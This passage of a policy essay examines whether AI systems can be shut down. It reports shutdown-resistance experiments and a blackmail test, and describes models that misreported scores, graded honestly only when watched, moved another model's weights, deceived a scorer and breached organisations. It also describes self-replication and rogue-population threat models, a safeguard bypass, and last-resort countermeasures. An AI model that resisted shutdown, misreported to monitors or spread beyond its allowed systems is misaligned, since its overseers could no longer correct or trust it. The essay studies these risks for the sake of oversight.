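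A single agent's score can also be misleading. Wijk and colleagues think that agents working together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. OpenAI found that agents given more computation for reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Testers who ran one agent at a time on a small budget could have missed much of what the model did in July. Tests with large groups and large budgets would be more realistic, but they would cost more and be harder to contain.

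Models may also distort their own results. The July agents worked hard to deceive the scorer into giving them higher scores. A model with a reason to seem weak could use similar skills to keep its score below the threshold. Developers can reduce this risk by training the model to perform the task as well as it can and by comparing its score with its behaviour elsewhere, but they cannot be sure they have found the limit of its abilities.

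These problems are all reasons to test often and to set the threshold well below the dangerous level. If progress tripled in speed, a developer that tests every three months would have to test every month to keep the same margin. But a low threshold would also stop the training of some safe models, and a company could lose months of work to a false alarm. Developers therefore need to decide before testing who will stop the training and what evidence would allow it to resume. On 27 June, the staff on call had to decide this while the test was already running.

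## Can a system that resists or has spread be stopped?

OpenAI took days to notice what its agents were doing in July 2026, but it could then stop them by ending its own test runs. That would not have been enough if the model had blocked the shutdown or if copies had been running on machines OpenAI did not control. Researchers have tested for both dangers in controlled settings.

### Experiments on shutdown resistance

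Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known experiments on whether models resist shutdown in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would trigger a shutdown, so a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the list. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

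*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only after they told it that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

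Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, built a similar test, mainly for their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity* reports how often the model obeyed at once in 1,000 runs of each version of the test.

| What the researchers told the model or changed | Obeyed at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
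| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model itself will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after it has handed in its answers | 100% |

The DeepMind team counted any delay as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its work, so the 7% does not mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns. Palisade counted only successful resistance. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

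Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some models still resisted shutdown. The DeepMind team found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own, which also told the model exactly what to do to accept the shutdown. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small, independent, one-week replication using Palisade's code. Despite an instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23% in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted in another 100 runs with wording based on DeepMind's.

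Zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. Even at 0.3%, a company that stops thousands of agents a day would see several failures daily. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their wording would work in other settings.

### Self-preservation or confused instructions?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda think unclear instructions explain most of the behaviour. The user had asked for both the maths and the shutdown, and Gemini's written reasoning included attempts to find a way to do the maths anyway. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not obey at once, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. The same was true of 89% of the failures after an advance warning, though there were fewer of those.

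A commenter on the post objects that the warning was not very ambiguous, since a pupil who has agreed to let someone take their pen during a quiz would not normally hide it. One of the investigators replies that an escape room is a better comparison, because a player who hears that picking up the key will end the game early may assume that the warning is part of the game.

Palisade never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and its researchers also put the behaviour down largely to a drive to complete the task. The remaining dispute is about how worrying such a drive is. Another commenter argues that this is exactly the reasoning behind the theory that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown. On this view, a model needs no lasting wish to survive, because each time it is given a task it can work out that staying on would help. An investigator answers that when a goal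 comes from the instructions, people can overrule it by writing better instructions. He would be much more worried by a model that brought its own goal to every task.

Confused instructions do not explain every experiment in which a model resisted shutdown. In 2025, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where a supervisor planned to shut them down, and Claude 4 tried to blackmail him. A comment under the DeepMind post quotes Anthropic's finding that most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the replacement model shared their priorities. Anthropic thought the cause might be a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

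Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that Palisade's results are good evidence about catastrophes, because the experiment covered a single task and involved no serious harm. Most of the resistance that remained after explicit instructions came from one model, and clearer wording might have removed the rest. He adds that an AI might value human welfare as well as its task, which would give it a reason to accept shutdown before a disaster. These points fairly limit what the experiments prove, but they give little reassurance about a system whose goals nobody has been able to check.

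A more basic limitation for emergency shutdown is that the experiments measured whether a model would cooperate with a mechanism it could interfere with. The researchers could have switched off the machine at any time. An operator who can end a process from a separate system does not need the model's cooperation, so the practical lesson is to put the switch where the model cannot access it and to test it against a model that is trying to stay on.

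### Models that protect other models

Keeping the switch out of one model's reach is less useful if another model controls access to it. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a 2026 study of this problem by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, who tested seven models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM 4.7.

The models worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the two roles DIGIT describes, a model either assessed another AI agent's performance or managed the server that held that agent's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown. All seven models sometimes acted to prevent this by misreporting results, interfering with the shutdown or moving the weights. The highest rate in any condition was 99%, which some news reports wrongly gave as the rate for every model.

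Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the instructions did not mention protecting the other agent (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The models learned about that agent from documents they read during the task. Some graded it honestly only when they believed people were watching, and otherwise changed its scores.

Toback raises two possible explanations other than wanting to protect another AI. The models may have been pattern matching, repeating a familiar kind of story, or they may have applied their safety training too broadly. A model trained to be careful about deleting things might hesitate to delete another model for the same reason it would hesitate to delete a customer's files.

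Whatever the cause, the result matters for companies that use one model to monitor another. Suppose a monitor can detect 90% of dangerous runs but deliberately fails to report a third of those it detects. The company would then learn of only 60%. Using a monitor from a different developer may not solve the problem, since the behaviour appeared in models from several companies. A developer can check for the behaviour by planting known violations among the runs and counting how many the monitor reports.

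### Can models copy themselves?

A model that copies itself to other machines could keep running after the original is gone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-replication into component tasks, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a working copy. Models' success rate on these tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute ran these tests in controlled, simplified settings and has not shown that a model could complete the whole process on the open internet.

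Doing well on the individual steps of self-replication is much easier than completing all of them in sequence. If there were five independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. At 90% per step, it would succeed about 59% of the time. The ability to finish the sequence could therefore arrive fairly suddenly, after years in which models had seemed to fail at the final step. A model that could retry failed steps would gain this ability sooner.

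In the later Berkeley study, some models moved another model's weights to a different server without anyone asking them to. But they already had access to the weights, and the servers were simulated. A real developer should protect its weights far better, and copied weights can't run until a person or an AI agent finds enough hardware.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR considered what a population of rogue AI agents would need to sustain itself: a copy of the weights, a steady supply of computing power, and a way of avoiding the authorities. They found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large, provided its members were capable enough.

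The second requirement makes the population resemble a business. Suppose each copy costs $50 a day to run, earns $60 a day and needs $100 to set up another copy. Ten copies earn enough surplus each day to pay for an eleventh, so the population doubles in about a week. If stricter identity checks cut each copy's earnings to $45, it would lose $5 a day and could not keep running. Agents could steal computing power instead, but their victims would have a reason to look for them.

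### Five cases, from easiest to hardest

How hard a system is to stop depends mostly on who controls the machines it runs on.

| Where the system runs | Who has to stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One company's servers | The company's own staff | Acting in time, with a switch the model cannot reach |
| Several cloud providers | Every provider | One of them may be slow or refuse |
| A thief's hardware, using stolen weights | Police, or another state | Finding the hardware, which a government may be protecting |
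| Anyone's hardware, using open weights | Everyone who has a copy | Nobody has a list of the copies |
| Consumer devices | Millions of owners, or the firms that supply their software | Copies can return from any device that the clean-up misses |

A company can stop a system that runs on its own servers even if the system's agents are active elsewhere. The July agents ran code on Hugging Face's machines but depended on a model at OpenAI for every decision. Programs that an agent has already installed may keep running after the model is stopped, but the model can no longer direct them.

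Shutting down even an ordinary commercial model may require more than one set of staff. Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres (Vox, *How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026). If a system runs at five cloud providers, and each independently has a 90% chance of disconnecting it within an hour, the chance that all five do so is 59%. Developers can improve those odds by agreeing with providers beforehand on a contact, a way to prove that an order is genuine, and a drill. These are administrative problems that companies can solve with existing technology.

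The developer's passwords and contracts have no effect on a stolen copy. If a criminal rents servers to run it, the provider can still shut those servers down once somebody identifies them. If a hostile state runs it in a guarded data centre, stopping it means negotiation or sabotage. Chip-level controls might eventually work on some of these machines, but no usable version exists yet. RAND's 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies therefore treats protecting model weights as part of preparing for them.

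### What recalling an open-weight model could mean

Open-weight models can spread without being stolen, because anyone can download them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. MIRI estimated that a Chinese company would need about six months to catch up after an American pause, which suggests a similar gap, since several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The lag varies between abilities, and an open-weight model that matches a closed one on standard tests may still be worse at long tasks. But if these estimates remain roughly right, a government that shuts down a dangerous closed model may have only months before anyone can download a similar one.

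Recalling an open-weight model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Authorities could order websites to take down the files, forbid cloud companies from running the model and make possession illegal. These steps would stop most businesses and casual users. But if 100,000 people had downloaded the model and 99% of them deleted it, 1,000 people would still have copies and could make more.

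Hardware would still limit who could use the copies. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of eight H100 chips. Most households could not run the full model, although compressed versions need less memory. A small company could easily get the hardware to run it. There may therefore be fewer working systems than copies of the file.

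MIRI's draft treaty would not close this gap, because a machine could run DeepSeek-V3 and still fall below the treaty's registration threshold of 16 H100s. To stop people from running a dangerous open model, a government would need a much lower threshold and would have to inspect far more ordinary businesses.

Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest readiness grade to the two technical alternatives, models that work only on particular hardware and models that resist retraining. For now, a developer's only dependable control over an open-weight model is deciding whether to publish it.

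Blocking the publication of open-weight models also hinders defenders. Hugging Face investigated the July attack with an open-weight model because commercial models refused to help. A rule that allowed most releases and blocked only models with specified dangerous abilities would preserve much of their usefulness to defenders, if testers could identify those abilities reliably.

### MIRI's emergency measures

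Barnett and colleagues also drew up an initial list of measures for a system that is already out of control.

They begin with tracing, which means finding the hardware a rogue system runs on. Investigators might follow its internet addresses, or use watermarks and text detectors to recognise its output. In an optimistic case, they would find it in a few data centres and switch it off. If many copies were running on home computers or a network of hijacked machines, tracing could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

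Other measures would limit the system's spread. Cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people. Security teams could look for weaknesses in widely used software before an AI exploits them, and governments could ask the public not to help rogue systems. Identity checks were one of the harder obstacles for earlier models in the UK institute's tests, though later models may be better at passing them.

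Slowing the spread also makes incomplete tracing more useful. Suppose a population of 1,000 copies doubles every week, and investigators remove 99% of them in one sweep. The remaining ten would grow back to 1,000 in under seven weeks. To shrink the population with weekly sweeps, investigators would have to remove more than half of it each time. If better identity checks slowed the doubling time to four weeks, removing about 16% a week would be enough. Governments could therefore gradually suppress a slow-growing population without finding every copy, but they would have to keep searching for as long as anyone could restart it.

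Circuit breakers protect the systems that an AI might disrupt, such as stock markets, power grids and supply chains. They can stop one failure from causing others while the search continues. They limit the harm without stopping the AI, so they belong with the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

In case all of this fails, Barnett and colleagues suggest three further measures, only as subjects for research: shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and using cyber weapons that spread widely.

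### Three global options

Michael Vermeer of RAND looked more closely at such last resorts because, as he told Vox, people propose "wild options" without asking whether they would work. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It covers only actions with global reach that the United States could take alone at short notice. That excludes cutting power to particular data centres, which Vermeer thinks would often be the better choice if authorities knew where the system was.

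**Shutting down the internet** would be meant to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating, but it would not remove the copies. One approach would be to withdraw the routing information that the largest networks use to direct traffic. The US government would need to control nearly all of those networks at once, and most are probably based outside the United States. Automatic safeguards at other networks might also reverse the change.

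The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks like a somewhat easier target. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers were shut down. An AI could also use numerical addresses directly, since, as Vermeer notes, the naming system exists mainly for people's convenience.

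Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. The internet has over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. Any of these approaches would also disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems. People would then have to organise the hunt for the remaining copies without the internet.

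**An electromagnetic pulse** from nuclear weapons detonated high above the ground would be meant to destroy the electronics an AI runs on. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse by a factor of ten, and large data centres may have similar protection. The attack could therefore ruin the power grid but leave the data centres' electronics working.

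Other nuclear powers would probably see the explosions as the start of a war. Even if they did not retaliate, the AI might recover from backups while people had lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that less destructive methods would probably be better where authorities can identify specific targets.

**Counter-AI tools** are programs that would attack the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another, a hunter-killer AI, would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The hunter-killer might have the use of whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find hardware wherever it could, and this advantage could make up for some restrictions on the hunter-killer's behaviour.

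He finds these tools more promising than the other two options, but they are speculative. A hunter that waits for human approval may be too slow, and one that acts without it could itself get out of control. An off switch built into the vermin would let people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it first. The Berkeley results suggest that a hunter built from a current language model might also be unwilling to delete another AI.

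Vermeer considers combining the three, using counter-AI tools first, then restrictions on the internet, and the pulse only as a last resort. He thinks even this might fail. His paper is a preliminary study of a few options, and a plan prepared with other countries could include many local actions that he left out. He recommends making such plans before a crisis and concludes that the lack of good remedies makes prevention much more important.

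### Where shutdown stops being real

Among the five cases, the main division is between a system running on several cloud providers and one whose weights have been stolen. Up to and including the cloud case, somebody can list every copy, and each copy runs on a machine whose owner can be reached and has a legal duty or a commercial reason to comply. Governments can require shutdown by law in these cases, and companies can practise it. Once the weights are in unknown or hostile hands, the authorities have to search for copies and cannot know when they have found them all. Tracing and identity checks are still worth having, because removing most of the copies may save many lives, but they do not provide a shutdown capability.

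The deadline in the response-time condition is therefore often the moment when the weights leave the developer's control, which may come before any visible harm. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about nine minutes. OpenAI's new procedure allows up to an hour for an alert and a decision, so a person following it would be far too late. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to 100 megabits per second, the same transfer would take about 15 hours. Automatically blocking large transfers would be better still.

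Publishing weights is easier to control because the developer chooses the date. Testers can take weeks to examine the model, and a delay costs the developer some business but does no permanent damage. After publication, nobody can be sure of stopping every copy, so a regulator who wanted to keep that ability would have to block the release based on test results, before the model had harmed anybody. The AI Kill Switch Act does not give the Secretary the power to block a release on those grounds.

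## Who should hold the power to shut AI down, and would they use it?

A power to shut down AI helps only if its holder is willing to use it, and it does harm if abused. In the United States, Ted Lieu wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy wants the companies that own the models to decide. Few people in the industry object to the idea of a switch. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, has endorsed switches under human control, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has suggested that society might want rules requiring them.

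### Companies, governments or a council of governments

On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he feared that an open-ended requirement would affect search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

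A company can usually act fastest because its staff know the system and control the servers, but it loses revenue by shutting the system down. An official loses no revenue but knows less about the system, and would be blamed for an outage while getting little credit for preventing a disaster. Officials may also want the power for other purposes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government is very unlikely to stop a cyberattack with such a law and far more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum when they might otherwise have competed on safety.

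States could hold the power too, as California's report recommends. On 9 November, Lieu asked the industry whether it would prefer one federal rule or fifty state ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. He would still let states go further than a federal minimum. States could then act if the federal government didn't, but one governor's order could disrupt a service that people use nationwide. Hale (2026) reported in September, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch.

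Lisa Klaassen and Frazier ask what a switch would shut off, when it would do so and who would control it, and the answers depend on each other. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given level. The intervention owner may not be the developer, since a cloud company might be able to disconnect a chip and a network operator might be able to block an address. Whoever orders a shutdown has to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked.

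Leaving the decision to companies works badly if an agent can switch models. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software around it. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can switch to another company's. Under Kennedy's bill, each company would have to decide separately to stop serving the agent. A federal official could give the same order to every American developer but would have no authority over a Chinese one.

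MIRI's researchers think an agreed international system would carry less risk of authoritarian lock-in than a US National Project. If other governments have to agree to a shutdown, no single government can use the switch to disable its rivals while its own AI keeps running. Barnett and Scher still rated the risk as medium. Shared control would protect the United States and China from each other more than it would protect their citizens or a third country that both wanted to hold back.

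Requiring agreement also makes it more likely that nobody acts. Suppose two officials would each order a shutdown in 5% of false alarms and fail to order one in 20% of real emergencies, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | False alarms that lead to a shutdown | Real emergencies without a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 5% | 20% |
| Both must agree | 0.25% | 36% |
| Either can order it | 9.75% | 4% |

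A law could combine the last two rules by letting either official stop a system for three days but requiring both to extend the order. The system would keep running in only 4% of emergencies, and most wrongful shutdowns would end within three days. MIRI's draft treaty similarly lets the head of its technical body act alone to tighten a limit for thirty days. The benefit depends on how independent the officials are, so two members of the same president's cabinet would be a poor choice.

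### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government got two AI products taken off the market in June 2026 without a kill switch law. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied by suspending both products for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

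The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, described this as making a cyber weapon usable. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

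Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and outsiders can't compare the results with the government's concern because the government's letter gave no details of it.

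The legal basis was also uncertain. Export rules allow the Commerce Department to require a licence by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this authority plausible but notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. An essay from the Harvard Law Review raises further doubts, partly because the letter restricted the models themselves without specifying what controlled technology people could obtain through them.

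On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American organisations, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, nearly three weeks after the order. Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models.

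The order hurt customers as well as Anthropic. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that it harmed cyber defenders, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. British users lost access to the models without warning because of a foreign government's letter. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* treats this as a reason to worry about relying on American AI. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* concludes that the order did not improve safety.

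The case is useful evidence on the dispute between Lieu and Kennedy. Anthropic reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, then withdrew the models within hours of the order. If the company alone had held the power to shut Fable down, it would have stayed online. That would have been a dangerous failure if Sacks was right about the bypass, but the correct decision if Anthropic was right about it.

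An independent test of the bypass would have helped more than giving the switch to someone else. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair legal process, so it was not asking for Kennedy's arrangement.

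Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack would take and how easily someone could find the technique. On Anthropic's account, the bypass Amazon found would score low for added ability. Officials could use such a scale to decide when to act. But the companies drafting it would benefit from lenient scores, so an outside body should do the scoring.

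### Abuse against critics and rivals, and attacks on the switch

Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the administration's concern extended beyond Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, though it did not order the company to do so.

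This evidence shows how hard it is to rule out a political motive when officials give no reasons and follow no published standard, but it does not prove there was one.

The threat of a shutdown may be enough to influence a company. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove lists the government's ability to switch off its models among the risks to that sale. Such a company has a reason not to criticise the government, and outsiders would see no order to challenge. The threat would be less useful if shutdown orders required written reasons, expired automatically and received a quick hearing before a judge. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for court review but sets no expiry date.

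Competitors could misuse the power too. Amazon had little obvious reason to harm Anthropic, since it invests in the company and supplies it with computing. But another firm could look for a weakness in a rival's model, report it to the government and gain customers during the suspension. It would probably find one, since Anthropic believes no provider can yet make a model completely resistant to such bypasses. If every model has some reportable weakness, officials can choose which company to punish. It would be harder for them to favour one company over another if they had to test all comparable models for the same fault before keeping one offline.

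Attackers could target the shutdown procedure even if chips had none of the built-in switches that worried Nvidia. They might forge an order, steal the password of someone who carries orders out, or fake evidence of a rogue AI so that officials shut systems down themselves. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that a kill switch would bring about the disaster it was meant to prevent.

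The more one command can turn off, the more harm a false shutdown can do. A company could divide its service into ten regions with separate credentials, so that a thief with one set could disable only a tenth of it. But a real shutdown would then require ten commands to work. If each has an independent 99% chance of working, all ten will work about 90% of the time. For a service that hospitals rely on, the extra protection may be worth the lower reliability, provided staff can reach any region where the command fails. For an internal test, where a false shutdown does little harm, one switch is better.

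### Why dependence makes shutdown harder to order

In a poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, half of American adults said AI development should pause. Support for a pause might fall if people expected their own hospital or employer to lose a service. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt business processes overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, thinks smaller companies are more exposed because many rely on the same few frontier models.

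Many businesses have not prepared to stop their own agents either. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, which sells security software, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in this result, but the weakness would be serious even if the true figure were somewhat lower.

Officials also need more evidence to order a shutdown when businesses depend heavily on the system. Suppose a shutdown would prevent $50 billion of harm in a real emergency. If it would cost $1 billion, an official who weighs only these sums should order it once the chance of a real emergency passes 2%. If greater dependence raises the cost to $20 billion, the chance has to pass 40%. Gathering enough evidence to move from 2% to 40% could take days, delaying the decision even if the monitors and engineers work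 as fast as before.

A fallback would reduce this cost. A bank might use a new model to detect fraud and keep the previous version ready. If copies of the new model were found to be helping an attacker, the developer could send the bank's requests to the old one while bank staff checked large payments by hand. In the example above, a fallback that avoided 90% of the cost would cut it from $20 billion to $2 billion and lower the official's threshold from 40% to 4%. Regulators already expect hospitals to have backup power, and they could require fallbacks from companies that provide AI for essential services.

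Anthropic already does this on a small scale. When the new filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the company sends it to the weaker Opus 4.8. The June order also left Anthropic's other models running, so customers could switch to those. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so few businesses could have rebuilt important work around it. The same order against a model that companies had used for two years would have caused far more disruption.

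An older model from the same developer may share the fault that led to the shutdown, but a rival may not have enough computing power to take on the extra customers. If a developer with 40% of the market closed all its services, its competitors would have to expand by two-thirds at once. Falling back to the developer's own smaller model avoids this shortage, because the shutdown frees the chips that the larger model was using. Essential services would ideally have both kinds of backup and a manual procedure.

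A fallback also has to work when a shutdown happens. Instructions written for one model may fail on another, and staff forget manual procedures they never use. A hospital could find these problems by using the weaker fallback model for a small share of its work every week and for all of its non-urgent work for an hour each quarter. Officials would learn from these exercises how much disruption a shutdown would cause, which they would otherwise have to guess during an emergency.

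### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND tested how senior officials might approach such a decision. Over two months beginning in spring 2025, it ran the same simulated crisis with four groups totaling 50 participants. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts.

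Each exercise lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way in other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later, after investigators had found that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

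The participants' choices depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its help at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first turn could ruin the response in the second.

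Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible for the attack. Participants would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could authorise these steps in advance, so that officials could contain an attack without first identifying the attacker.

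All four groups doubted that the United States could carry out a widespread shutdown of networked machines. They wanted to turn off only the riskiest systems, but they did not know which those were or what else would fail if they were shut down. Many of the robots might be imported, so officials would also need help from foreign manufacturers. Some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines, and two groups discussed the security and civil rights problems this could create. One group noted that the AI might have compromised the telephone and internet networks that officials would use to send a shutdown order.

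The exercise also gave some evidence of how officials might behave under pressure. Participants said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. Two groups disagreed about whether to ask the public to destroy machines that might be dangerous, because people might destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

An exercise like this can reveal missing plans and conflicts between options, but it cannot show how likely the crisis is or how often a shutdown would succeed. RAND's designers decided that the agents would spread worldwide, so it is unsurprising that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which makes the groups harder to compare. Participants' decisions did not cause anyone to lose money or electricity, and real officials might hesitate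 much longer over an order that would.

The scenario's week of uncertainty now looks realistic. For about nine days, until OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, an official with full legal authority to shut down the system would not have known which company to call.

### The pauses and cancelled releases of 2026

Developers also stopped some of their own work in 2026. The table sets these decisions beside the government's order.

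| What stopped | Who decided | What led to it | How long it lasted | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the suspension to all users | A report of a way around Fable's safeguards | Nearly three weeks for the public | Anthropic and its customers |
| Some OpenAI training, August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | OpenAI |
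| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests, summer | Anthropic | Its models had breached three real organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic |
| Further OpenAI training, testing and tool use, September | OpenAI | New incidents involving its agents | No end date announced | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release | OpenAI | Poor results in internal safety tests | Indefinite | OpenAI and customers waiting for the model |

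Axios reported that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on models it was preparing for release. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it allowed its largest training run to proceed. The pause delayed OpenAI's work but did not make it abandon a product.

The September pause was broader, covering nearly all work in which OpenAI's most capable models used software tools. The Press Trust of India links the pause to the agent that got past a network restriction on 20 September, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards. That condition is sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had been met.

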